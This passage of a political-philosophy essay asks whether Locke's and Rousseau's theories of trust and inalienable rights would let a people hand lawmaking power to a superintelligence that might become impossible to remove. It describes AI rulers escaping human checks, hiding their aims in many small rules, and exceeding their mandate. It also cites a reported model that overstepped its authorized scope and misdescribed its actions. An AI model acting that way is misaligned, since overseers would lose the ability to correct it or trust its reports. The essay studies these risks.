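The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson used the Protestant idea that nobody can hand over his conscience to make a different argument. A man can't believe something because a ruler orders him to, so he can't transfer control of his beliefs even if he wants to. This seems true of beliefs, but laws mostly require obedience, which people can promise and often do. Hutcheson's argument would therefore protect citizens who think the superintelligence is wrong, but it wouldn't show that they were unable to make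 it their lawmaker.

Without the religious premise, Locke's argument still rules out a majority giving a superintelligence arbitrary power over a minority, but it does not clearly rule out a surrender that everyone understands and agrees to. This exception matters little in practice, since some people in a country of millions would certainly refuse. Still, it means Locke has not refuted Grotius on grounds that everyone can share.

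### Nozick on selling oneself

Olsthoorn reports that Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), accepted that a free system would let a person "sell himself into slavery". If rights over oneself are property, and I own myself the way I own my car, it seems that I can sell myself. Olsthoorn thinks this explains why modern followers of Locke waver about slavery. They have dropped the idea that God owns people, and without it a ban on selling yourself looks paternalistic. Some define self-ownership to exclude such a sale, which their critics call an ad hoc repair.

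If Nozick is right, a person may sell himself, but his neighbours may not sell him. A superintelligence could then rule at most those who had individually signed themselves over to it. A referendum could not give it the right to rule a whole territory, since some of the people living there would have voted no. Nozick's position therefore does not support cases 3 and 4 if the grant includes arbitrary power, and a defender of those cases has to show that the grant does not include such power.

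Another objection is to the sale itself. A person, unlike a car, may change his mind after he is sold, and the buyer can then keep him only by force, because of something he said years earlier. Courts are usually reluctant to enforce even ordinary contracts this way. A singer who walks out on an opera house may have to pay damages, but no judge will force her to perform. This approach holds people responsible for past choices and still leaves them free to make new ones. A libertarian could reply that the seller knew all this when he signed, so the objection is less conclusive than the point about neighbours.

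### Simmons on inalienable rights

An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give away. In *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Treatises* (1983), the American philosopher A. John Simmons questioned Locke's reputation as a defender of such rights. He concluded that Locke did not think citizens' inalienable rights set the limits on government, and that Locke probably did not consciously defend the idea of inalienable rights at all, except when discussing the power of fathers. Short quotes this conclusion in *History "lite" in modern American bioethics* to attack it as bad history.

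The wording of section 23 gives Simmons some support. Locke says there that a man lacks power over his own life and so has nothing to give, not that he has a right which he is forbidden to give away. He also says that a man can forfeit his life by committing a crime, so the right to life can be lost.

People plainly have the power to run their own affairs, but not the power to destroy themselves. If the only limit is that they cannot give what they do not have, they might be able to give a superintelligence all of their power to govern themselves. The limit would only stop them from giving it the power to destroy them.

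In *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government*, Glenn disagrees with Simmons and holds that Locke does teach inalienable rights, through his absolute ban on suicide. On this reading, the ban also supports Locke's arguments against slavery and for revolution and limited government.

The best evidence against Simmons comes from two later passages. In section 149, Locke says that people never lose the right to protect "what they have not a Power to part with". In section 168, he names something they cannot give away. He says that people keep the right to judge whether they have good cause to resist their rulers, and that "this Judgment they cannot part with".

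Simmons's reading can account for part of this, because Locke derives the right to judge from the claim that a man has no power over his own life. The two sides may disagree mainly about what to call the result. Either way, a people that gave a superintelligence every power it could give would still have the right to judge that the system had become a danger to them.

### Permanent rulers

None of this prevents a people from appointing a permanent ruler. Locke lets the majority give the power to make laws to one man and his heirs (section 132). A people that has given its political power to a perpetual assembly "cannot resume it" while that government lasts (section 243).

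Permanence is no bar because Locke's argument limits how much power people can give, and says nothing about how long they can give it for. A farmer can give his neighbour a permanent right to draw water from his well, since the well is his. He cannot give the neighbour permission, even for one afternoon, to burn down somebody else's barn. In the same way, a people could appoint a lawmaker for ever if it held only powers that were theirs to give. They could not appoint a dictator for a week with the right to kill whomever he pleased. (Whether they can bind their grandchildren is another matter.)

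Even a permanent grant of power is conditional, though Locke says the people "cannot resume it." Section 243 makes an exception for rulers who forfeit their power by misconduct, and in section 149 Locke treats the legislature's power as held in trust for certain ends. The people have therefore entrusted their power rather than alienated it, and they can dismiss a permanent legislature for betraying that trust, though not because they are tired of it.

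Locke also says in section 243 that the people may give a permanent assembly "Direction and Authority" for providing its successors. A people appointing a superintelligence could handle upgrades the same way. The constitution might specify who may build a new version, what tests it has to pass, and when it takes over, so that each new version would hold power by the people's original choice. It is less likely that they could tell the system to replace itself with whatever it liked, because they would then be obeying a lawmaker they had never chosen in any sense, which section 141 rules out.

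Locke allows one man to make the laws but rejects absolute monarchy. These positions are consistent if the lone lawmaker's power is less than absolute. In section 91, an absolute prince holds all legislative and executive power alone, so his subjects have no impartial judge to turn to when he injures them. By this definition, a superintelligence that made the laws would be an absolute ruler if it also ran the police and decided every complaint against itself, but not if it left independent courts to apply the laws.

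### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

For Locke, then, a people can appoint a permanent lawmaker, and perhaps a single one, but it cannot give that lawmaker arbitrary power. He never defines "arbitrary". A superintelligence could govern by published laws for fifty years without wronging anyone. Nobody would go hungry, the trains would run, and the courts would be fair. But no person or institution could stop it if it began to wrong people.

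One might say that power is arbitrary only when its holder uses it, or has a right to use it, against the public good, in which case the imaginary system would have no arbitrary power. Several passages support this meaning. In section 135, Locke says that a legislature's power, even at its greatest, is limited to the public good. In section 139, he says that absolute power "is not arbitrary by being absolute", using the army as an example. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can hang him for deserting, but neither may take a penny of his money. Their power is absolute, but only for preserving the army and the country.

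Modern republicans hold instead that power is arbitrary whenever nobody can check it, however well its holder behaves. (Republicanism here is a tradition in political philosophy, not the American party.) Philip Pettit, its best-known recent defender, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, the imaginary system holds arbitrary power even after fifty good years. Layman (2014), in *John Locke's Republicanism*, finds a similar idea in Locke. On his reading, Locke thinks that being free consists in having nobody hold arbitrary power over you, so the absence of such power is not merely a way of protecting freedom.

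The text also supports this meaning well. In section 22, Locke says that freedom under government means having a standing rule to live by, and not being subject to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary will of another man". In section 138, he says that a man's property is not secure, even under "good and equitable laws", if his ruler has the power to take what he pleases. In section 13, he objects to a ruler whom everyone has to obey "whether led by reason, mistake or passion", so his objection covers even a ruler who is led by reason and might do no harm.

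Locke's discussion of prerogative creates a difficulty for both sides. Prerogative is a ruler's discretion to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes even against the law. In section 210, Locke calls it an arbitrary power "left in the Prince's hand to do good". He cannot mean a harmful power here, so "arbitrary" sometimes just means discretionary. But he also thinks that people may allow their rulers some of this discretion, so republicans cannot use his ban on absolute arbitrary power over people's lives to rule out every decision that a machine makes at its own discretion.

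Locke requires more of a ruler than published laws. In section 137, he says that absolute arbitrary power and governing without settled laws can "neither of them" serve the ends of society. He evidently counts these as two faults, so a ruler might correct one and keep the other. A superintelligence could also publish its laws but change them too often for people to live by. If it rewrote the tax code every night and posted it at dawn, nobody could plan a year's work around it. In section 142, Locke adds that laws must not vary in particular cases, and that there should be one rule for "the favourite at court, and the country man at plough". A superintelligence would therefore have to refrain from writing a separate law for each citizen, even if it could show that the individual laws worked better.

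### Whether the argument reaches unchecked power

Locke's argument works only if "arbitrary" means the same thing throughout. When he says that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, he means that nobody has a right to destroy himself. If the word meant "unchecked", the premise would look false, because Locke says in section 4 that people in the state of nature run their lives "without asking leave". A man can decide which field to plough without supervision, so he has some unchecked power over himself and could presumably give it to someone else. Locke's premise therefore implies that no ruler can have a right to destroy people, but it does not yet rule out a ruler free from human control.

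In section 23, Locke says that freedom from absolute, arbitrary power is so closely joined with a man's preservation that he cannot part with it. In section 149, he says that people cannot hand over their preservation, "or consequently the means of it", to someone's absolute will. A check on the ruler is one of those means. Locke might therefore say that someone who has no right to destroy himself also has no right to give up what keeps others from destroying him.

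This makes the conclusion depend on how dangerous the ruler is, and Locke was thinking of dangerous men. He says in section 13 that absolute monarchs "are but men", and in section 137 that nobody can be sure a commander's will is better than other people's. Supporters of rule by a superintelligence would answer that it is not a man and that its will is better.

The people would need to know this before the vote, but their evidence would come mostly from tests and from a period when the system lacked the power they were about to give it. Locke says in section 92 that a man who would be insolent and injurious in the woods would probably be no better on a throne. But someone who behaves well in the woods may not go on behaving well once nobody can stop him.

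Locke also explains how peoples came to make this mistake. In section 94, he supposes that at first they may have let "one good and excellent Man" rule with no safeguard except their confidence in him. The arrangement became a custom, which then brought in successors "of another Stamp". A machine need not die, but someone may retrain it or install a new version, and voters who had trusted the original would then be ruled by a different system.

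As long as people are uncertain about a superintelligence and its later versions, the argument from danger seems strong enough to rule out giving it unchecked power over their lives. The argument would lose most of its force if they could somehow be sure of the system and every later version.

Republicans who follow Pettit do not have to estimate how dangerous a ruler would be, because they think a person with a master is unfree even if the master is perfectly reliable. But they need to explain why a people has no right to accept a master. Even if people are unfree under a kindly ruler, it does not follow that their consent to him is void, and Nozick would say it is valid.

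### What this means for cases 4 and 5

In case 4, a referendum gives the system lawmaking power permanently, for stated ends and under published laws, and the people can remove it if it breaches these terms. Permanence is no objection. The power is not arbitrary in either sense, because the system has no right to act against the public good and the people can check it. The grant would still have to exclude any power Locke thinks no lawmaker can have, such as a right to enslave people or deliberately make them poor (section 135).

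It would also have to leave out the power to tax people without their consent. Locke says in section 140 that taxes need the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives. He adds in section 142 that this rule matters most where the legislature is always in session. A superintelligence would never adjourn, so a people that appointed one would have to keep an elected body or hold referendums to approve its taxes. Case 4 is therefore valid for Locke only if the machine cannot raise its own revenue.

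Case 5 has the same terms, except that nobody can in fact remove the system. If power is arbitrary only when someone uses it, or has a right to use it, against the public good, the grant is as valid as in case 4. The system has no right to harm anyone, and if it did, it would be acting without authority, although nobody could stop it. If unchecked power is always arbitrary, the grant is void even if the system never harms anyone.

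The passages on property and on the ruler "led by reason" suggest that Locke would have rejected case 5. His argument justifies rejecting it only when combined with the claim about danger, but together they seem to be enough if nobody can be sure of the system.

The verdict is harder to apply if the system was removable at first. Suppose a people votes for case 4, and over the next thirty years the engineers who could run the power stations without the system retire without anyone training replacements. The wording of the grant has not changed, but case 4 has become case 5, and nobody could say exactly when. If Locke's limit forbids unchecked power, a people that wanted to stay within it would have to keep training engineers it did not otherwise need.

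## Locke on trust, and on who judges whether a ruler has broken it

If a people can remove a superintelligence for breaking the terms of its appointment, somebody has to decide whether it has broken them. Grotius thought the idea of government as a trust failed on this question, because no court stands above a king. Locke agreed that no such court existed but left the decision to the people, so a king could still lose his power.

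### How a ruler loses power

In section 149 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke calls the legislature's power "fiduciary", meaning that the people have entrusted it to the legislature for certain ends. Those ends limit the power, so a legislature that plainly neglects or opposes them forfeits it. The power then returns to the people, who may place it wherever they think safest.

In sections 221 and 222, Locke says that legislators break their trust when they try to seize people's property, make themselves masters of people's lives, or put absolute power over the people "into the hands of any other". He lists fear and folly as possible causes alongside ambition and corruption, so a parliament could break its trust while meaning well, for instance by giving a superintelligence absolute power in a panic about a rival country.

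Some breaches are easy to recognize, even without a theory of the public good. In sections 214 to 217, Locke says that a government dissolves if its prince enforces his own will in place of the laws, stops the legislature from meeting or debating freely, changes how the people elect it without their consent, or delivers the people to a foreign power.

A breach does not always justify force. In section 207, Locke compares two men who rob him. A highwayman with a sword demands his purse, which may hold less than twelve pence. Locke may kill this man, because no court could give him back his life. He hands the other man £100 to hold while he gets off his horse, and the man refuses to return it. This man has taken far more, but Locke may not even hurt him, because Locke can sue. Resistance to a ruler becomes lawful only when the ruler blocks the legal remedy.

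In case 4, where the people can remove the system for breach of its terms, they would therefore have to use the removal procedure before they used force. Locke says in section 155 that an executive that uses force to stop the legislature from meeting puts itself at war with the people, who may remove the obstruction by force. The same would apply if the system forcibly prevented the removal vote.

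### The people as judges

Locke writes in section 240 that "The People shall be Judge", and asks who should decide whether a trustee or deputy has acted well, if not the person who appointed him. He treats trustees and deputies alike, but his argument is more convincing for deputies. A shopkeeper can dismiss the assistant she sends to market whenever she is unhappy with him, but someone who has put a house in trust usually has to ask a court to remove the trustee.

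Locke can defend letting the people judge their ruler by pointing out that there is no court to ask. If the people may not judge, the ruler will in practice judge itself. Grotius could reply that the people would then be judges in their own case, and Locke partly accepts this. In section 241, he says that God alone judges who is in the right, but that people decide for themselves whether the ruler has put itself at war with them and whether to fight.

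Locke calls this decision to fight an appeal to heaven. His example is Jephthah, the biblical commander who went to war with the Ammonites and left the verdict to God. In section 168, Locke says the people have no constitutional power to pass a binding sentence on their rulers, but they do have a right, older than any constitution, to judge whether they have good cause to resist. So a people ruled by a superintelligence would have this right even if its constitution provided no way to remove the system. The removal procedure in case 4 gives the people a peaceful alternative to fighting.

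Locke says in the same section that people cannot part with this judgment. Suppose a people agreed that only the superintelligence could decide whether it had become a danger to them. If it began to destroy them and denied it, they would have to accept its word and submit. Their agreement would give it a liberty to destroy them, and Locke thinks nobody can grant that, because nobody has a right to destroy himself.

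This argument relies on Locke's religious premise about life, but his argument in section 240 does not. If you can never dismiss your deputy, however badly he fails, you have given your power away rather than entrusted it to him. This shows that a people that entrusts its power keeps the right to judge. It does not show that a people must entrust its power rather than give it away, which is the claim Grotius disputed.

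Locke's argument would still allow a people to take advice from a second AI system, appointed to inspect the first and publish warnings. But the constitution could not make the inspector's verdict final, because a people that had to believe the inspector would be no safer than if it had to believe the ruler.

### Whether people would notice a breach

This assumes that people can tell how their ruler is behaving. In section 209, Locke says that a governor who really means his people well cannot fail to make them "see and feel it", just as a father cannot fail to show his children that he loves them.

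A superintelligence might mean well and still fail to show it. Suppose it closes a fishery for six years because it predicts that the fish will otherwise die out. The fish survive, and the villagers see only that they lost six years' income and that there are plenty of fish. A father has a similar problem with a child who needs a painful injection, but the child will grow up and understand, while the villagers may never understand the system's calculations. If they followed Locke's rule, they would wrongly conclude that the system did not care about them.

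A superintelligence might also mean harm and convince people that it meant well. Locke does not deny that rulers can do this. He claims that good intentions will show, not that every appearance of good intentions is real. In section 210, he describes rulers who show "Pretences of one kind, and Actions of another", and relies on their actions to reveal their intentions. He imagines a man on a ship whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, where captives could expect to become slaves. Crosswinds, leaks and a shortage of men sometimes force the captain to change course, but he always turns back toward Algiers. No single turn proves where he is heading, but eventually the passenger cannot help believing that the captain is taking him there.

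In section 225, Locke says that people rise up when a "long train of Abuses", all tending the same way, makes the design visible to them. Locke's passenger can see the pattern because he knows roughly where Algiers is and which way the ship is heading. A far more able captain could choose a route on which every stretch looked like the way home. A superintelligence could make a change through ten thousand harmless-looking technical rules, so that nobody saw more than a few of them. There might also be no design to find, if the system had slowly drifted away from what people wanted.

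Critics objected that Locke's doctrine would cause constant rebellions. Locke replied in section 223 that people are slow to abandon forms of government they are used to, and in section 225 that they will put up with great mistakes and many bad laws. This reassured readers who feared disorder. Such patience was fairly safe when rulers were slow too, since a king might need years to build up an army and fill the courts with his friends. People who take ten years to lose patience would be in much greater danger from a ruler that could do the same things in a week.

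NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. The pattern was visible only to OpenAI, which could still examine the model and decide not to release it.

Locke's account has an advantage over theories that require people to understand their ruler's reasons, because it lets them judge a ruler by its effects on them. In section 161, he says that when people dispute a use of discretionary power, its tendency to do them good or harm will "easily decide that question". People could judge a superintelligence by whether they had food, work and fair trials, even if they couldn't follow how it ran the economy.

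But some harms show up late. A system might let the country's grain reserves run down for ten years while bread stayed cheap, and nobody would feel the harm until a harvest failed. In *Locke on Prerogative*, Schönegger and Sætra (2023) see serious difficulties in asking a people to decide what has harmed it, even when its rulers are human, because it is unclear what a group can know or what it should do when equally informed members disagree.

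People could reduce the problem by writing terms whose breach anyone would notice. The grant might require a vote on removal every four years, with paper ballots counted by people, so that cancelling the vote would be an obvious breach. This would protect them less against a system that won every vote by controlling what voters heard. In section 222, Locke counts corrupting elections as a breach, and says that representatives must be free to decide after "examination, and mature debate". But he had in mind bribes, threats and promises, which people witness.

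### Rost on rulers who are far more able than their subjects

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Pettit's republicanism, for example, requires that citizens can tell when their rulers interfere with them arbitrarily. Rost says nobody has had to state this assumption, because it has always been true. Locke comes close in section 165, where he remarks that "princes are but men, made as others", though he says this to excuse good princes for their small mistakes.

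Rost's preprint tests an arrangement milder than cases 3 to 5. In it, a superintelligence has authority over a limited field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and they have to renew its authority from time to time. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. There are six tests:

- Legitimacy asks whether the system has a defensible right to rule, and not just superior knowledge.
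- Accountability asks whether it has to explain itself and face consequences.
- Corrigibility asks whether people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination asks whether people can effectively contest what it does.
- Subsidiarity asks whether it does only what lower levels of government cannot do.
- Resilience asks whether the rest of government could carry on if it failed.

Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of these tests structurally, because of the gap in ability rather than the limits of today's technology. It fails on legitimacy because citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot follow. Better tools might let people read reasoning that is now hidden inside a machine, but they would not help if no human could follow it. It fails on non-domination because a legal power to override the system does little for people who lack the practical ability to use it.

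It fails on subsidiarity because the system would do almost everything better than the institutions below it, so the limits on its role would gradually weaken. Legislatures would give it authority over one subject after another. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because it had worked. Because policy fields overlap, it could also keep finding reasons to expand its own. The proposal also fails on resilience because the system would become a single point of failure.

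Rost classes the problems with accountability and corrigibility as contingent, meaning that technical progress might solve them. But accountability has a deeper problem, because overseers must be able to evaluate a superintelligence in order to read its reasoning, question it or punish it. If they cannot, all three checks weaken. By contrast, even if a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governors and replace them.

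Rost thinks better institutions might solve two of the four structural failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the system's job, and several systems could check one another. The other two failures, on legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory.

Rost answers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn such a ruler by pointing out that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely pass on accountability. The tests can therefore tell one institution from another. But Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual checks working, so the checks fail almost by definition. The paper does not settle whether a real superintelligence would be that far beyond its overseers in every field. People can judge some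 results, such as whether trains run on time, without understanding how they were produced.

Rost, who directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, says that theories that treat government as a trust seem to suit a superintelligence well, because they base its authority on a duty to serve people and do not require people to understand it. Rost also says that these theories require people to be able to assess how it performs and to end the arrangement. Locke's trust depends on the same two abilities, and section 209 simply assumes the first. Rost accepts that people might judge a system by its record, but warns that the system could shape the measures they judge it by.

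### Prerogative

Locke lets the executive act outside the law for the public good, a power he calls prerogative, so departing from the law is not always a breach of trust. He gives three reasons for this power in section 160: the legislature is not always in session, it is usually too large and slow, and nobody can foresee everything the laws would need to cover. His example in section 159 is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

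He even lets the executive use this power to reform the legislature. Some English towns had hardly a building left but still sent as many members to Parliament as a populous county. Locke says in section 157 that the people could do nothing about this while the government lasted. But in section 158 he allows the king to correct the number of members each place sent, following "true reason" instead of old custom, and says the community would be certain to approve.

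A defender of case 6, where the system enacts what it predicts the people would will, might cite this passage, since the king sets aside an established arrangement without asking anyone, on the ground that people would approve. But he does it to give them a fairer say in making the laws, whereas the system in case 6 makes the laws without them.

Schönegger and Sætra argue that scholars have neglected prerogative, and that it makes Locke's executive much stronger than his admirers suppose. On their reading, the executive may use prerogative in ordinary times as well as emergencies, limited only by the public good and the people's right to resist, which brings Locke close to Hobbes. If they are right, a superintelligence with executive power could override statutes every day, as long as the people benefited.

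This reading leaves out some of the limits. In section 152, Locke says that an executive with no share in making laws is accountable to the legislature, which may replace it at will. He adds in sections 162 and 163 that the people may define prerogative by express laws, and that this takes nothing from the prince that was rightfully his. These controls are weaker if the executive can veto laws, because such a ruler, Locke says, is subordinate only as far as he consents, which "will be but very little". A people that gave a superintelligence executive power would therefore have good reason to deny it a veto.

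Locke's reasons for prerogative also do little to justify it for a superintelligence that makes the laws itself, as in case 4. Such a system would always be in session and could write an exception within minutes, so it would seldom need to act outside its published laws. Locke's reasons apply better to case 7, where the system may suspend laws during an emergency but not make any. A human legislature may be too slow to deal with a flood, but it could review the system's actions afterward.

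### "God-like princes"

In section 165, Locke says that English kings had the most prerogative when they were wisest and best. People saw that these kings acted for the public good, so they did not complain when a king went beyond the law. In section 164, he says that a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative", because prerogative is only a power to do good.

Locke comes nearest to imagining a ruler of superhuman ability in section 166. He says "God-like princes" had "some title to arbitrary power" by the argument that absolute monarchy is best because God governs the universe that way. He reports this argument without endorsing it. It requires princes who share God's goodness as well as his wisdom, whereas a superintelligence could be extraordinarily able without being good.

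Locke then warns, citing an old saying, that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. Successors with different aims treat what the good princes did as a precedent, and claim a right to do the same things for worse purposes. Locke denies that this right ever existed, but says that people have sometimes had to go through public disorder to get this recognized.

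He thinks the first governments went wrong in a similar way. Early peoples trusted a good man to rule without safeguards (section 94) because, he says, they had never lived under a tyrant and were poor enough that there was little to covet (section 107). Ambition and luxury later led princes to have interests separate from their people's (section 111). A people choosing its first superintelligence would also have no experience of a bad one.

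### A ruler that does not die

Part of this warning would not apply to a superintelligence that never died or changed, because it would have no successor. That would be an advantage over a king, assuming nobody retrained or replaced the system.

But other people could still use its precedents. A faction that gained control of the system could cite decades of accepted practice for acting outside the law. Even if the system itself stayed the same, it might behave differently in new conditions. A system that governed well through fifty years of plenty might respond to famine in a way nobody had seen.

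In section 164, Locke also says that a weak or bad prince who claims the powers of a better predecessor gives people "an occasion to claim their right, and limit that power". A ruler that stayed good would never give them this occasion, so its discretion might only grow. After eighty years, nobody alive would remember auditing its accounts or refusing one of its requests. If it then went wrong, the people trying to control it would have no experience of doing so.

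### The right to prevent tyranny

Locke argues in section 220 that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. He says that telling them they may set up a new legislature only once the old one is gone amounts to telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty afterwards, which he calls "rather Mockery than Relief".

Locke does not say how early the people may act. In his example of the ship, a passenger may start looking for a way to save himself once he is persuaded that the captain is heading for Algiers. People ruled by a superintelligence might see no persuasive sign of danger until it was too late to act.

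In case 5, the people have the right to remove the system but no way to do so. Locke gives some support to the view that this is enough, since he does not make rights depend on strength. In section 228, he mocks the idea that Ulysses should have preached submission to his companions because the giant Polyphemus, who was eating them in his cave, "had now the power over them". They still had the right to resist. The subjects in case 5 would have it too, and it is written into their constitution.

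But unlike Polyphemus's prisoners, the people in case 5 are trapping themselves, and in section 149 Locke does not let people give up the means of preserving themselves. In section 226, he argues that the people's right to resist is the best protection against rebellion, because those in power are the most likely to rebel against the laws and need to see how dangerous that would be for them. Case 5 also weakens this deterrent, because a ruler that nobody could remove would have nothing to fear.

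Section 220 by itself does not make case 5 wrongful from the start, because the system might never become a tyrant. The man on the ship reacts to the captain's steering, and Locke does not say that it is wrong to board a ship without lifeboats. One could also argue that section 220 gives people a right to prevent tyranny, not a duty, so they may choose not to use it. That argument is weaker, because it fails if they are giving up something inalienable.

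Together with section 149, it probably does, if the voters know they will never be able to remove the system. They would knowingly give up the means of protecting themselves, and the right they kept would be the kind of remedy Locke calls mockery.

If the people reasonably expected to be able to remove the system, their grant of power could be valid when they made it. If they later found that they were losing that ability, Locke's right of prevention would let them act before it was gone. They could train engineers or build a separate power supply without accusing the system of anything. They would not be taking away something the system owned, because Locke argues in section 163 that a ruler has no right to any power except for the people's good.

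The people would still need a lawful way to take these steps. Locke says in section 149 that the people's supreme power cannot operate until the government dissolves, which is hard to reconcile with a right to prevent tyranny. In England, Parliament could limit the king while the government continued. In case 4, the system itself makes the laws, so the people would have to keep some powers when they appointed it, such as the powers to inspect it and to fund the engineers who could replace it.

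## Rousseau's argument that a people cannot give away its will

Locke lets a people give someone else the power to make its laws, as long as that power is limited and the people can take it back for a breach of trust. Rousseau denies that a people can give this power away, even to a ruler who would never abuse it. In *The Social Contract* he defines sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, the will of a people directed at its common good. He argues that a people can transfer power but not its will.

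Three of his arguments for this share one paragraph of the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* (book II, chapter 1). Another comes from his attack on slavery in book I, chapter 4. They are easier to test separately:

1. A will cannot bind itself for the future.
2. A ruler's will may agree with the general will, but nothing guarantees that it always will.
3. A people that promises simply to obey ceases to be a people.
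4. Someone who renounces liberty renounces being a moral agent, and a contract of total obedience gives him nothing in return.

Engineers might one day answer the argument about guarantees by building a superintelligence that reliably served the common good. The other arguments do not assume an unreliable ruler, so they would still apply to it.

### The social compact

All four arguments rely on Rousseau's account of how a people comes into being. In book I, chapter 6, he supposes that people can survive only by combining their strength. But each person's strength and liberty are his main means of protecting himself, so he needs a way to pool them without putting himself at the mercy of others. Rousseau wants an association that protects each member with the force of all and still lets him "obey himself alone".

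His solution is that each person gives himself, with all his rights, to the whole community. This may seem an odd proposal from a writer who denies that a people can give itself to a king. The difference is that each member gives himself to a body he belongs to, and everyone else does the same. He gains over the others the same right that he gives them over himself. Since the terms are equal, nobody has an interest in making them harsh. (Rousseau softens this in book II, chapter 4, where he says that people give up only what matters to the community, though the community decides what matters.)

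The agreement creates a new body with a will of its own. Its members together are the Sovereign when they make laws, and each is a subject when he obeys them.

A superintelligence could not easily join on these terms. If a million citizens put themselves under its direction, each would give it a right over himself without gaining a similar right over it. If it put itself under their direction in return, they could overrule it, and it would have no authority to override them.

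### A promise to will what someone else wills

Rousseau thinks a people may say that it wills what a certain man wills today, but cannot promise to will whatever he may will tomorrow, because it makes no sense for a will to commit itself in advance. He adds that no being has to agree to something contrary to its own good.

However, people often bind themselves to future actions. If Anna promises on Monday to drive her brother to hospital on Friday, she has a duty to do it even if she would rather stay in bed that day. Her promise cannot make her want to go, but her duty does not depend on wanting to. Likewise, a people might be unable to settle today what it will want in ten years and still be able to promise obedience.

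Rousseau has a better argument in book I, chapter 7. If Anna makes a promise to her brother, only he can release her from it. But a people that makes a law for itself is like someone who makes a contract with himself. No one else is party to the law, so the people can release itself whenever it likes. Rousseau concludes that no fundamental law can bind the people, "not even the social contract itself".

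But in the same chapter, Rousseau lets a people make binding agreements with outsiders, such as a treaty with a neighbouring state, provided the agreements do not violate the social compact. A people could try to make such an agreement with a superintelligence, promising obedience in return for good government.

Rousseau rejects contracts between a people and its rulers in book III, chapter 16. One of his three reasons is that the supreme authority cannot put a superior over itself. This assumes the point in dispute unless one of his other arguments supports it. Another is that an agreement with particular persons cannot be a law, because laws have to be general. This is a weak objection to appointing a ruler, since in the next chapter he lets the people appoint its rulers by acting for a moment as a government instead of as the Sovereign.

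His third reason is the one that best applies to a superintelligence. Nobody stands above the people and their ruler to enforce a contract between them, so whichever side has the force decides whether to honor it. Rousseau compares this to giving a man all your goods on condition that he gives back as many as he pleases. Kings depended on soldiers who might desert, so a superintelligence that ran its own weapons and factories would have even less reason than a king to fear the people it ruled.

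A defender might still point to cases where it makes sense to restrain one's future will. A man who drinks too much may give a friend his car keys before a party and tell him to ignore any later demand for them. A people that distrusted its own temper might put its missiles under a superintelligence's control for the same reason. But the man expects his keys back in the morning, and his friend has no right to refuse if he asks for them when sober. The example supports restraining a people during a panic, but not a grant that survives the people's settled decision to end it. If the system could decide for itself when the panic was over, it might never give back control.

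### Agreement by design

According to *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a ruler's will may agree with the general will on some point, but the agreement cannot last, because a particular will tends to favour some people over others, while the general will tends to equality. Even if the two always agreed, nobody could guarantee it. The agreement would be "the effect not of art, but of chance", where "art" means deliberate skill. On this view, subjects whose king looks after the poor for thirty years have been lucky.

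Rousseau knew of no way to make such a king on purpose. He thought every government, once it held the public power, sooner or later usurped the sovereign authority (book III, chapter 18). He hoped at most to remove the temptation. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, his advice on reforming the Polish constitution, he proposed barring every king's son from the throne. He reasoned that a king who could not pass on any power he seized would have to seek glory in useful works.

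Engineers might be able to build a superintelligence that reliably served the common good, and to show that it would continue to do so. It would have no children to enrich and no desire for luxury. Its agreement with the general will would then be an effect of art, meaning deliberate design. Its will would still be a particular will in the sense that it would not be the will of the whole people, but it would lack the partiality that Rousseau's argument relies on.

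This answer works only if the guarantee is real. Engineers could guarantee at most that the system would serve the goal they had built it to serve. If they misunderstood the common good, or secretly put their own interests first, the system would permanently serve the wrong goal. Citizens who could not check the engineers' work would again be relying on luck, this time in who their engineers were. But these doubts are about whether anyone could supply the guarantee, and if someone did, this argument of Rousseau's would fail.

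Rousseau says in book II, chapter 12, that a people may always change its laws, even the best ones, and asks who could have a right to stop it if it chose to harm itself. For him, the right to decide does not depend on deciding well. A people with a perfect ruler would therefore have less reason to change its mind, since any change would be for the worse, but it would still have the right to do so.

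### A people that promises to obey

Rousseau says in book II, chapter 1 that a people that promises "simply to obey" dissolves itself by making the promise. His reason, given in book I, chapter 7, is that the Sovereign owes its existence to the social compact, so it cannot submit to another Sovereign without violating the act that created it. Violating that act would destroy the Sovereign, and something that no longer exists cannot create an obligation.

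Rousseau's argument depends on what makes a group of individuals a people. Grotius said that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau replies in book I, chapter 5, that this gift is a public act, so there must already be a people able to deliberate and make it. Individuals enslaved by one man, however many, are only a crowd with a master. A group is a people because its members decide things together. If fifty million citizens stopped deciding things together, they might still share a language, but they could no longer make an agreement as a people.

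If citizens who surrender their will lose only the title of "a people" in Rousseau's special sense, they could think good government worth the loss. Rousseau even accepts that citizens may end the social compact if they all agree to (book III, chapter 18).

But ending the compact would not leave the people with a duty to obey the superintelligence, just as a chess club that votes to disband cannot also require its former members to pay subscriptions to another club. A dead man's testament can bind his executors, but only because courts survive him and enforce it. If the Sovereign dissolved itself, nothing would be left to enforce its last decision except the system that benefited from it.

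Rousseau's argument is most convincing when applied to those who vote against surrender. In book I, chapter 5, he asks what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. The minority must accept majority decisions only because everyone once agreed to that rule. If 90 percent of citizens vote to end the compact and obey a superintelligence, they also end the agreement that obliged the other 10 percent to accept the result.

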